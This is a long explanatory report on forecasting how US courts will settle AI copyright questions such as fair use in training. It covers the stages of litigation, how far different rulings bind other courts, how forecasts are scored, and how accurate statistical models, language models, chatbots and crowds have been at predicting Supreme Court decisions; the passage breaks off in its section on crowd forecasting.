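# Forecasting how and when courts will settle foundational AI legal questions

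## What would it take for a court to settle a question about AI?

Courts in the United States are working out how laws written before modern artificial intelligence apply to the companies that build it. Most of the disputes concern generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, which produces new text, pictures, music or computer code. Developers train these systems by copying an enormous collection of existing material, much of it under copyright, and adjusting a program until it predicts that material well. A lawsuit over this copying is a training case. A lawsuit over what the finished system produces, such as copied text, a false statement about a person or harmful advice, is an output case. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), counted dozens of copyright suits over AI models moving towards decisive rulings. Researchers,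 online forecasting communities and traders on prediction markets try to predict how courts will rule on AI. They first have to decide what counts as settling a question, because a US court's answer can apply to two parties, a handful of states or the whole country.

### The open questions

One main question is whether a developer may copy copyrighted works for training without permission, on the ground that this is "fair use". A related question is whether it matters if the developer bought its copies or took them from a pirate website. Another is whether the developer, the business that offers the system to the public, or the user is liable when a system reproduces someone's text, defames a person or gives advice that leads to injury. The last is whether anyone can own a copyright in what a system produces, given that the US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author.

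Fair use carries most of the weight in the training cases. It is a defence: the developer concedes copying, or loses on that point, and argues that the law permits this copying anyway. Congress declined to define it. The legislative history in WashU's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)*, a university library page, gives the reason, which is that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and each case turns on its own facts. Judges instead weigh four factors, whose statutory wording SUNY Oneonta's *Fair Use* reprints:

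1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial a part;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. In May 2025 guidance, summarised by Cleary Gottlieb, the Copyright Office thought that training would often pass this test, though less easily where the model produces material for the same market. The second factor weighs against copying works that are highly expressive or unpublished. The third seems to weigh against developers, who copy whole books, but the Office said it might do so less if safeguards keep protected passages out of the model's answers. Under the fourth, the Office counted lost sales and licence fees.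 It also endorsed a newer theory, "market dilution", under which a flood of machine-made novels could reduce sales of the novels used in training even if no sentence is copied. The statute gives no factor a fixed weight, so two careful judges can apply the same test to similar facts and disagree.

### One lawsuit, step by step

Suppose a novelist in Oakland discovers that an AI company in San Francisco trained a chatbot on her books. Copyright is federal law, so she files a complaint in a federal district court, the lowest of the three levels of federal court. She can ask the judge to declare the copying unlawful, to forbid it by injunction, or to award money. The company generally has 21 days to answer. If she drops the suit or the two sides settle at this stage, no one else's rights change.

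The company's first chance to end the case is a motion to dismiss. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, lists the usual arguments, including that the complaint doesn't describe a legal wrong or that the plaintiff cannot show she was harmed. At this stage, the judge assumes the facts the novelist alleges are true. A dismissal can end the suit, but judges often let a plaintiff fix the complaint and try again. Judges seldom fully decide fair use on a motion to dismiss, because it depends on facts about the company's copying that are not yet in evidence.

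If other authors have sued the same company elsewhere, a special panel of federal judges can send all the suits to one judge for pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. One judge in New York is handling the suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this way. A single trial judge's opinion can then affect many plaintiffs at once, but it is still a trial court's opinion, and any case that survives goes back to its original court for trial.

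The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and produce witnesses to testify under oath. This is how the novelist learns which datasets the company used and where it got them. The judge rules on what the parties must disclose, not on who is right. The case ends at this stage only if the plaintiff gives up, the parties settle or, rarely, the judge ends it to punish serious misconduct.

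The novelist may also ask to represent every author in her position. If the judge certifies a class, the result will bind all its members except those who opt out, and any settlement will need the judge's approval. The side that loses on certification can ask the appeals court to review the decision straight away. Certification doesn't decide whether the company broke the law, but it increases the statutory damages the company could owe if it loses.

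Under section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025), a copyright owner may claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, instead of proving actual losses. The total depends on the number of works, not the number of copies. Section 412 generally limits these awards to owners who registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Within the range, a court awards what it "considers just". The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland criticise the law for giving little guidance beyond that phrase, and they found awards that were arbitrary, inconsistent and excessive.

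Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay a class of authors $1.5 billion over books downloaded from pirate sites. That is about $3,000 a book, which implies some 500,000 books. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the deal in July 2026. If a jury had found that every book was infringed, statutory damages would have been between $375 million and $15 billion, or up to $75 billion for wilful infringement. A company with a good defence may still prefer to settle rather than take that risk. Because parties who settle give up their right to appeal, no higher court will review the trial judge's ruling in that case that the training itself was fair use.

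After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no material fact is in dispute. If the judge grants the motion in full, the case ends in that court; if only in part, the remaining issues go to trial. In training cases, this is usually when a court first rules on fair use, and the ruling binds only the parties. District court decisions never bind any other court, according to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout from Georgetown's law school. In June 2025, two judges in the same California district ruled within days of each other. Both found training to be fair use on the facts before them, but one sent the question of pirated copies to trial and the other thought the piracy did not "move the needle".

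Few civil suits reach trial. When one does, a jury of six to twelve people decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, or a judge decides if both sides give up the jury. A verdict resolves the dispute between the novelist and the company, but it contains no legal reasoning for a later judge to follow.

The loser can then appeal. Twelve regional courts of appeals sit above the district courts, each covering a territory called a circuit. The novelist's case goes to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. Three judges, drawn at random, read the trial record and look mainly for legal errors. They can affirm, reverse or send the case back for more proceedings. In routine cases they often issue opinions that set no precedent. If they do issue their opinion as a precedent, it binds every district court in the circuit. It also binds later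 three-judge panels of the same court, as the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, explains. Judges in other circuits can follow it if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to. The appeal is the first stage at which the novelist's suit can produce a legally binding answer for other cases.

Parties must ordinarily wait until the trial court has finished before they can appeal, but a trial judge can certify an important and doubtful legal question for an earlier, "interlocutory" appeal, which the appeals court can agree to hear. The first appellate ruling on AI training came from such an appeal. Thomson Reuters, owner of the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a search tool. The trial judge ruled for Thomson Reuters on a large part of the case in February 2025, then certified two questions,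 calling them "hard": whether the summaries were original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's use was fair. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, answered both in favour of Thomson Reuters. An interlocutory appeal can set a precedent before any trial, but it can also leave the rest of the lawsuit unfinished.

A party that loses before the panel may ask the same three judges to reconsider, or ask for rehearing en banc, before the court's full bench (in the large Ninth Circuit, a subset of it). The full court can overturn the panel, and an order granting rehearing en banc usually vacates the panel's opinion while the full court rehears the case. The appellate rules disfavour en banc rehearing, and the Federal Judicial Center quotes Judge James Oakes, who thought most cases "either too unimportant or too important"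 for it. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported in November 2026 that Ross had asked the full Third Circuit to revisit the ruling.

The last stage is the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases. The loser has 90 days from the judgment, or from a refusal to rehear, to file a petition for certiorari, the order by which the Court agrees to hear a case. Four of the nine justices must vote to take it, a practice that the Federal Judicial Center traces in *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four*. The Court's rules, in the version adopted in February (Supreme Court, 2026), require "compelling reasons" for granting a petition. The most common is a circuit split, in which two appeals courts have answered the same question differently. Any one petition is unlikely to succeed. The appeals courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year, while the Supreme Court hears oral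 argument in fewer than 100 (U.S. Courts). If the justices refuse the novelist's case, they express no view on it, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling remains law only in that circuit. If they decide it, every court in the country must follow their reading of the Copyright Act.

### Four degrees of "settled"

These outcomes differ in how widely they apply and how easily they can be undone, though a newspaper could report any of them as "court settles AI question".

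| Degree | Who must follow it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One trial judge's ruling | The parties to the case | An appeals court; other trial judges can simply disagree |
| An appeals court's precedent | Trial courts and later panels in that circuit | The full court, the Supreme Court or Congress |
| A Supreme Court decision | All federal courts, and state courts on federal law | The Court itself or, where the decision interprets a statute, Congress |
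| A statute | Everyone whom its terms cover | Congress, or courts that find it unconstitutional |

Courts may find the Copyright Office's views on training useful, but they need not adopt them, so official guidance does not settle the question. Congress has more power to settle it than any court because fair use is statutory. It could amend the statute to permit or forbid training outright, although judges would then have to interpret the new law.

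A ruling's reach also depends on exactly what the court decided. Mills reports the Third Circuit's ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use where a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. But Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, introduced it as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a highly similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's tool was not generative, because it returned passages from existing judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. A trial judge in Philadelphia hearing a case against a chatbot maker must respect the precedent but may find that it does not cover the facts. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test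 how far the ruling extends almost immediately.

A forecast such as "US courts will probably settle whether AI training is fair use by the end of 2026" can be true or false depending on which court has to rule. If one trial judge's ruling is enough, the forecast came true in June 2025. If it takes an appeals court's precedent, it came true in September 2026, provided that a case about a non-generative search tool counts. If it takes the Supreme Court, the nearest published odds concern only whether the justices will hear a case. PredictMarketCap's *Will the Supreme Court hear a case about AI and copyright law* (2026), which relays prices from the prediction market Kalshi, showed a 26% chance on 25 March 2026 that they would agree to hear one before 2027, with a decision to follow later still. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that 2026 was "unlikely to bring final answers" on training,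 which is compatible with everything that happened in the year.

Published forecasts vary in how well they define what would settle a question. On the play-money site Manifold, *By end of 2024, what will be the legal status* (2024) included the option that "a major court ruling or legislative action" would establish training as generally fair use, which traders put at 50%. Either a single district judge's opinion or an Act of Congress might have qualified, but the option's wording did not make clear whether the opinion would be enough. A Manifold question on new legislation, *Will Major Copyright Reforms Affecting AI-Generated Works Be Enacted by 2026?*, stood at 54%, but a change of law in the European Union or Japan would also satisfy it, so that figure is not an estimate of what Congress will do.

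*Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was about whether a court would make a company pay at least $100 million over its training data before 2026. The headline wording leaves unclear whether an approved settlement counts as an "order" to pay. The question opened and closed on 30 October 2025, thirteen days after a judge had given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The 104 forecasters put the chance at 15.5%, a figure that depends almost entirely on whether such a settlement counts. Good Judgment Open's *In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2025) was more specific, naming the case, the type of relief (an injunction over the use of the newspaper's material to train language models) and the deadline, and stating that an order would count even if a higher court suspended it. Forecasters there put the chance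 of an order at 20%.

### How to score a forecast

Once the question is fixed, three measures show how well a forecaster answers it. If the Supreme Court decides twenty cases and reverses the lower court in fourteen, someone who always predicts reversal is right 70% of the time without reading any of the cases. That simple rule is the baseline, so a forecaster with 70% accuracy has only matched it.

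Accuracy takes no account of confidence, which the Brier score does. Take the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the forecasts; lower is better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Three forecasters face the twenty cases:

- Ann is certain of reversal every time. She scores 0 on fourteen cases and 1 on six, an average of 0.30, worse than the coin-tosser.
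- Ben knows only the historical rate and says 70% each time. He scores 0.09 on fourteen cases and 0.49 on six, an average of 0.21.
- Chloe reads the briefs. She says 80% for fifteen cases, of which twelve end in reversal, and 40% for the other five, of which two do. Her average is 0.18.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Chloe is calibrated because her 80% cases came out as reversals 80% of the time and her 40% cases 40% of the time. Ben is also calibrated, but he can't tell a client anything about a particular case, and someone who checked only calibration would miss this. Unlike Ben, Chloe can tell likely reversals from unlikely ones, and the Brier score reflects that difference.

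Judging a forecaster's skill takes many cases. A 20% forecast on one lawsuit gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and we can't tell from either score whether 20% was a sensible forecast. Each foundational legal question about AI will produce only a few rulings, so most evidence about a forecaster's skill has to come from forecasts on other questions.

### Who wins, and when

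Predicting who will win is different from predicting when, but a question with a deadline can combine the two. Before its 20% question, Good Judgment Open asked the same thing about the New York Times with a deadline of 1 March 2025. That version correctly closed "No", but the result didn't show whether the newspaper would eventually get its injunction. The 20% question opened a day before the earlier one closed.

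On Metaculus, *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit* (2023) combined the merits and the timing in another way. Its 35 forecasters gave 53.2% to a settlement, 26.7% to a win for OpenAI and Microsoft, 15% in total to a win for the newspaper and 5% to "Other", with resolution due on 1 January 2026. Excluding settlement and "Other", these forecasts imply about a 36% chance that the Times wins if a court decides. Forecasters had less room to express a view on timing, because "Other" was the only one of the five options that could cover a case still pending at the deadline. The litigation had not yet reached summary judgment in January 2026.

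A forecast of timing works better as a series of dated probabilities, such as 10% that a binding answer exists by the end of one year, 35% by the end of the next and 60% by the end of the year after. Anyone can score each one as a yes-or-no forecast when its date arrives. The forecast of who wins is a separate probability, conditional on a court reaching the question.

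## How accurately have computer models predicted court decisions?

Most computer models of courts forecast who will win, not when the court will rule. Researchers have tested them most on the US Supreme Court, where the outcome is simple to define because the justices affirm or reverse a lower court's decision that they have agreed to review. The Court publishes how the justices voted, and political scientists have coded the votes and the basic facts of each case in the Supreme Court Database, a public archive that goes back to 1791. Researchers can therefore measure both case-level accuracy, the share of outcomes a model predicts correctly, and vote-level accuracy, the share of individual justices' votes it predicts correctly.

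A model's accuracy on case outcomes can differ from its accuracy on individual votes. In a 5–4 decision, a model that mispredicts only the deciding justice gets eight votes right and the case wrong. If it predicts a 6–3 reversal and all nine justices vote to reverse, it gets the case right and three votes wrong. Either score needs to be compared with the baseline of always predicting reversal, which has been hard to beat in recent decades because the justices tend to hear cases they suspect were wrongly decided.

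### Six facts against 83 experts

In 2002 the legal scholars Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim and the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn compared how well a statistical model and legal specialists could predict Supreme Court decisions in the term that began that October. Both had to make their predictions before oral argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the comparison.

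The model used six facts about each case: the circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (such as an employer or the federal government), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. It made its forecasts with classification trees, which are flow charts of questions that a program derived from 628 earlier cases decided by the same nine justices. Two trees identified cases likely to end in a unanimous liberal or conservative ruling. When they gave no clear answer, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote.

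The decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor first checked the direction of the lower court's ruling, and if that ruling was liberal, it predicted that she would vote to reverse. Two of that term's cases concerned race in university admissions, one at a law school and one for undergraduates, and they were identical on all six facts that the tree could use. It therefore made the same prediction for both, which was correct in the undergraduate case and wrong in the law school case.

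The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each predicted one or more cases in their own field and could consult any source except the other experts. The model predicted 51 of the 68 scored cases correctly, or 75.0%, while the experts got 101 of their 171 predictions right, or 59.1%. On individual votes the two were almost level, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. Martin and colleagues attribute much of the difference on cases to Justice O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote. The experts predicted the most liberal and most conservative justices well but were least accurate on her.

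The 16-point gap overstates the model's advantage. If the experts' majority vote counts as their forecast in each case and the seven ties are excluded, their score rises to 65.6%. The team also assumed that a third expert would have broken each tie with the group's usual accuracy, and found that a gap as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The 75% is the score for corrected forecasts, because a programming error meant that those first posted online were not the model's true output. The team compared the model with the experts but not with the rule of always predicting reversal.

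### One model for two centuries

The 2002 classification trees worked only while the same nine justices sat together. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) introduced a method designed to keep working as justices retired and were replaced. It used a random forest, which grows many classification trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their answers. The data came from the Supreme Court Database and included measures derived from it, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse and the political distance between a justice's record and the lower court's ruling.

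"A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United ..." (2017) tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on past Supreme Court decisions. For each term from 1816 onwards, the model trained only on earlier terms, predicted the new term's decisions and then added five trees. When the Court's membership changed, it grew a new forest. Over about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes, it correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes.

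Always predicting reversal would be a poor baseline, because the Court affirmed in about 60% of these cases. Reversal became the usual result only recently, accounting for 63% of cases over the last 35 terms of the study. Katz and colleagues therefore compared the forest with a rule that predicts whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. They chose ten terms because that window worked almost best in hindsight, which favours the rule. The rule scored 67.5% on cases and 66.2% on votes. The forest's lead of 2.7 points on cases is too large to be luck over 28,000 cases, but it amounts to only about one extra correct prediction per 37 cases. The forest also lost ground to the simple rules after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the most recent period and the one that matters most to a forecaster today.

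The random forest also uses some information that isn't available until after oral argument. One of its inputs is the time between argument and decision, which is useful because the quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. The program can legitimately update that figure each week while a case is pending, but a forecast made on the day of argument can't use it.

Josh Blackman, one of the three, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the algorithm's accuracy peaked at about 70% around 2016, that coding each case for it took too much time to be worthwhile, and that AI had "completely obliterated" the work. He thinks an AI agent would now predict a case far more accurately, but he gives no accuracy figure.

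### A language model that reads the filings

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) reports the strongest published result for a purpose-built model. Edward Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, started from Llama 3.1, a large language model whose trained weights Meta publishes, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The inputs came from documents available on the day of argument: the lower court's opinion, briefs from the parties and outside groups, and the oral argument transcript. Other language models condensed these documents into a structured summary, including what was legally at stake and how often each justice had questioned each side. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the decision. The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and repeated simulation combines the nine probabilities into one for the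 case.

Stiglitz tested the model on the 2024 term, which he had kept out of the training data. Some earlier work was less strict. A team led by Aaron Kaufman reached 74% accuracy on cases from 2005 to 2015, but it split them at random into training and test sets, so its model could learn a term's general leanings from some cases and use them to predict the others. Meta had released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began, so its original training data could not have included the rulings. The models that wrote the summaries are a possible weak point, since a newer one might have been trained on text that included the outcomes. Forecasts published before the rulings would remove that doubt, and Stiglitz has been posting them for the 2025 term on a public research log.

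He also reran the two older methods on the 2024 term, with some changes to fit the present Court. The table compares them with the always-reverse rule and FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people predict the Court's votes.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| The six-fact trees of 2002 | 72% | 68% |
| Katz and colleagues' forest | 75% | 68% |
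| The same forest, using only facts known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| FantasySCOTUS players combined | 76% | 81% |

In predicting case outcomes, the two older methods do no better than the always-reverse rule unless the forest's inputs include how long the justices took. Stiglitz's model does better than the rule by five cases. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases in his sample, so the rule gets 41 right, while his model got 46. The model predicted that the Court would affirm in nine cases and was right in seven, so it gained seven affirmances and missed two reversals. Someone who tossed a coin for those nine cases would get at least seven right about 9% of the time.

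### How much one term can prove

The same arithmetic applies to the comparison with people. A score from a limited number of cases has a margin of error, because another set of cases would have produced a different score. The usual estimate takes the accuracy, multiplies it by the error rate, divides by the number of cases, takes the square root and doubles it. For 82% of 56 cases:

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.051, and twice that is about 0.10.

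The model's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 72% and 92%. The league's players predicted 76.36% of 55 cases correctly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), which gives a range of about 65% to 88%. The ranges overlap heavily. If the figures came from separate sets of cases, it would take about 375 cases each, or nearly seven terms, to show that a six-point gap was not luck.

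The model and the players predicted nearly the same cases, so they can be compared on the cases where they disagreed. The players got 42 right and the model got 46. The most favourable possibility for the model is that they disagreed on only four cases and the model was right on all of them. Even that would be weak evidence that the model is better, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The gap may also be smaller than four cases. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by the size of the majority, and his percentages correspond to 44 right for the model and 42 for the players. The players had scored 83.05% a term earlier, so their accuracy changed more between the two terms than it differed from the model's.

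So 82% does not differ reliably from 76%. Stiglitz describes the model as surpassing human performance at the case level, but he urges caution because the number of cases is small. The players had advantages, since they could read commentary and change their predictions until the ruling came out. They were clearly better at predicting votes, getting 81% right against the model's 74%. That comparison rests on about 500 votes, but votes in the same case tend to be correlated, so they provide less information than 500 separate events would.

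The model's probabilities may be more useful than its accuracy. Its Brier score on cases was 0.16, while a forecaster who gave every case the same 65% or 73% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20 that term, so the model could somewhat distinguish likely reversals from unlikely ones. When it was at least 75% confident about a case, it was always right. On votes, its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average, which is good calibration for a model that works from text.

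### What the model learned from

To measure how much the justices' questions contribute, Stiglitz trained a second version that read the briefs and the lower court's opinion but not the argument transcripts. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The second version got 40 of 56 cases right, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have. It mostly predicted reversal and identified only three of the 15 affirmances, compared with seven for the version with transcripts.

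Roberts had found something similar in a study of 28 cases, in which the side that was asked more questions lost 86% of the time. The effect depends heavily on the justice. In Stiglitz's experiment, transcripts raised accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but barely changed it for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

Oral argument can also mislead people about how a case will be decided. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, describes the case of Okello Chatrie, whom police identified by demanding location records of phones near a crime scene. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such demands. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable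 searches.

Stiglitz's model was most accurate on the latest decisions, getting 90% of June's cases right, against 67% for March, April and May, even though the Court tends to release its most contentious rulings in June. He suggests that the June cases are controversial but predictable because the justices divide along familiar lines. The results by size of majority fit this explanation. The model correctly predicted eight of the nine 6–3 decisions, but only six of the ten 7–2 decisions and one of the six unanimous affirmances. A run of reversals in June would also explain part of the model's higher accuracy that month, since it leans towards reversal whenever other signals are weak.

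### Chatbots as forecasters

Stiglitz built a specialised system, but most lawyers who want a forecast will ask a general chatbot, and researchers have begun to test these too. A team led by Amit Haim, whose work Stiglitz summarises, prompted several general models about the 2023 term and found that they predicted between 76% and 82% of case outcomes correctly, slightly below the 83% that the league's players reached that term.

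In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the researchers concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual alignment of six conservatives against three liberals and depended little on the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

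A forecaster could score well this way by knowing only which president appointed each justice and predicting a 6–3 conservative win every time. When the Court does split like that, the forecaster gets all nine votes right. If the Court instead rules unanimously for the conservative side, the forecaster still gets the winner and six votes right, despite having misread the dispute as a partisan one. Someone would have to check the predicted line-ups to see the error.

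*Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, published by Next Big Idea Club, describes a test in which its writer gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case of the 2024 term. The model predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and, by Stiglitz's count, about one in six was 6–3.

The Economist uses general models in SCOTUSbot, a tool that publicly forecasts prominent cases. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited people to compete against it over the 2025 term, but the challenge page does not show who did better. One forecast that can be checked appears in The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, where the tool predicted that President Trump would lose the case over his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship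 by eight votes to one. He did lose, as Feldman records, but a Washington Post analysis before the argument had already rated his chances as extremely low, so the forecast shows little skill. Justice Sotomayor said AI forecasts of the Court show "we're way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. In Stiglitz's test, she and Justice Jackson were the easiest justices to predict, with 86% of each one's votes predicted correctly.

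The four chatbots that Stillwell and Harrington tested all date from 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general models about six months behind. A newer model might well avoid predicting partisan splits too often. But a term has fewer than 60 cases, so the margin of error will stay at about ten points however good the models become, and it will take several terms to show an improvement.

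### Facts that already contain the verdict

Research on other courts has produced much higher scores than these, but many are flawed because they come from training a model on published judgments, with only the part that announces the result removed, to recover that result. Researchers often study the European Court of Human Rights because its judgments are public and follow a standard layout, with a section on the facts before the legal reasoning. In 2016, a team led by Nikolaos Aletras applied this method to 584 of the court's cases, half of which were violations of the human rights convention, and reported 79% accuracy. The section on the facts was among the most informative parts.

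The court writes that section after it has heard the case and publishes it with the ruling, so judges focus on the facts that mattered to the outcome and leave out the rest. If a prisoner's complaint about an overcrowded cell succeeds, the judgment will probably give the floor area per inmate and the number of months. If it fails because the prisoner missed a deadline, the judgment will give the dates. A model can learn to recognise these differences without learning anything about how the court decides. A lawyer who needs a forecast has only the application and the other side's reply, which contain no such hints. Aletras's team acknowledged that it used the judgments as a crude stand-in for those documents. The 79% therefore measures how well a program can recognise a result from the court's own account of the case, and is an unreliable guide to how well the program would predict the result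 beforehand.

The same difficulty affects *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of 18,937 rulings by French appeals courts on where children should live after their parents separate. A language model extracted the relevant facts from the published decisions, and other programs then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Models trained on a single judge's past rulings scored as high as 92.85% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings scored 82.63%. Zambrano concludes that the identity of the judge affects the outcome. That is plausible, and the comparison is more reliable than either score alone because both kinds of model used the same sort of text. But judges also differ in how they write up facts, so a model trained on one judge's rulings could be learning that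 judge's writing style.

A study of this kind should use only text written before the decision. Stiglitz's inputs meet that standard, apart from the doubt about the summaries. A model trained on published fair use opinions would not, because the way an opinion describes the facts can hint at the outcome. For example, the Third Circuit's opinion in the Westlaw case introduces Ross as a would-be direct competitor, and a reader could guess from that description who won.

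### A case without a left and a right

Copyright disputes offer little of the information these models rely on. The 2002 trees predicted the votes of eight of the nine justices partly from whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. A ruling that lets an AI company train on novels is hard to label this way, because it favours a large corporation over individual writers but also a copier over property owners. The justices also did not divide neatly along ideological lines in the two copyright cases on fair use they have decided since 2010. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), over copied software code, three liberals and three conservatives sided with Google and two conservatives dissented. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), over a portrait based on a photograph, Justice Sotomayor wrote for a majority of seven against the artist's foundation, while Justice Kagan, another liberal,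 dissented with Chief Justice Roberts.

Two cases are also very few to learn from, and Stiglitz warns that performance may be unstable on subjects that rarely reach the Court. The Supreme Court Database files copyright under "economic activity", along with subjects such as bankruptcy and antitrust. His model got 12 of the 16 economic cases in the 2024 term right, but his figures imply that it predicted reversal in all 16, so it did no better than always predicting reversal. Transcripts of oral argument, which helped so much elsewhere, did not improve its predictions of votes in this category.

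Legal expertise may count for more here. In the 2002 contest, the experts beat the statistical model on cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. In one, the question was whether the wording of a federal employment statute prevented a defendant from moving a lawsuit out of state court. All three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The contest included only eight such cases. In 2024, Stiglitz's model got 11 of its 12 judicial power cases right, so a system that reads the filings may now do as well as experts on them. Whether that extends to fair use, which has a looser test, is untested.

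The base rate is the easiest part of this record to apply to AI cases. If the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Westlaw case, the petitioner would be Ross, which lost in the Third Circuit. According to Feldman, the Court has historically ruled for petitioners at least 66% of the time, and the reversal rate in the 2024 term was 73%. A forecaster who knew nothing else should therefore give Ross about a two-in-three chance, even though the only appeals court to rule on AI training went against it. Petitioners have this advantage because the Court chooses which cases to hear, so the figure applies only if the justices take the case.

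A correct prediction of reversal could still leave the main question open. Martin and colleagues counted a case as reversed if the Court overturned any part of the judgment below, or set it aside and sent it back for reconsideration. An order telling the Third Circuit to reconsider the effect on the market would count as a win for Ross but would not decide whether training is fair use. The 2002 team recognized this limit. Lawyers and policy makers often care more about the rule a court adopts than about who wins, but training a model to predict rules requires a reliable way to code them.

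A chatbot could read the legal arguments directly, and might predict decisions more accurately. But the error that Stillwell and Harrington found is especially worrying in AI cases, which attract enormous public attention but may still be decided on ordinary grounds. In the Westlaw appeal, a model biased toward treating the case as a political fight over AI would have given weight to the wrong factors.

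Most of the AI cases are also still below the Supreme Court. National Law Review notes that a justice has a long public record of votes and commitments, while forecasters often have much less information about a lower-court judge. It expects the reliability of AI predictions to depend on how new the legal issue is and how much is known about the people deciding it. In the AI training cases, the issue is new and less is often known about the judges. If Zambrano is right that the identity of the judge matters, a forecast for the Ninth Circuit also has to account for a randomly drawn panel, which the parties don't know when they decide whether to appeal.

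## How accurately do crowds and prediction markets forecast court cases?

A forecaster can combine many people's predictions instead of relying on a model or a few experts. The largest record of such predictions comes from FantasySCOTUS, the online league whose players did about as well as Stiglitz's model in the 2024 term. Prediction markets combine opinions through the prices at which traders buy and sell. Both methods have forecast Supreme Court cases fairly well. In the AI cases, small groups made most of the forecasts, and the rules for deciding who was right have mattered as much as the forecasts themselves.

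### Choosing the crowd

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, who also built the random forest, studied the league in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017). They used 636,859 predictions of justices' votes, made by 7,284 participants on 425 cases decided between November 2011 and June 2017. Anyone can join the league for free, with or without legal training, and the top prize has ranged from a "golden gavel" trophy to $10,000. Players predict whether each justice will vote to affirm or reverse, and they can revise a prediction until shortly before the ruling.

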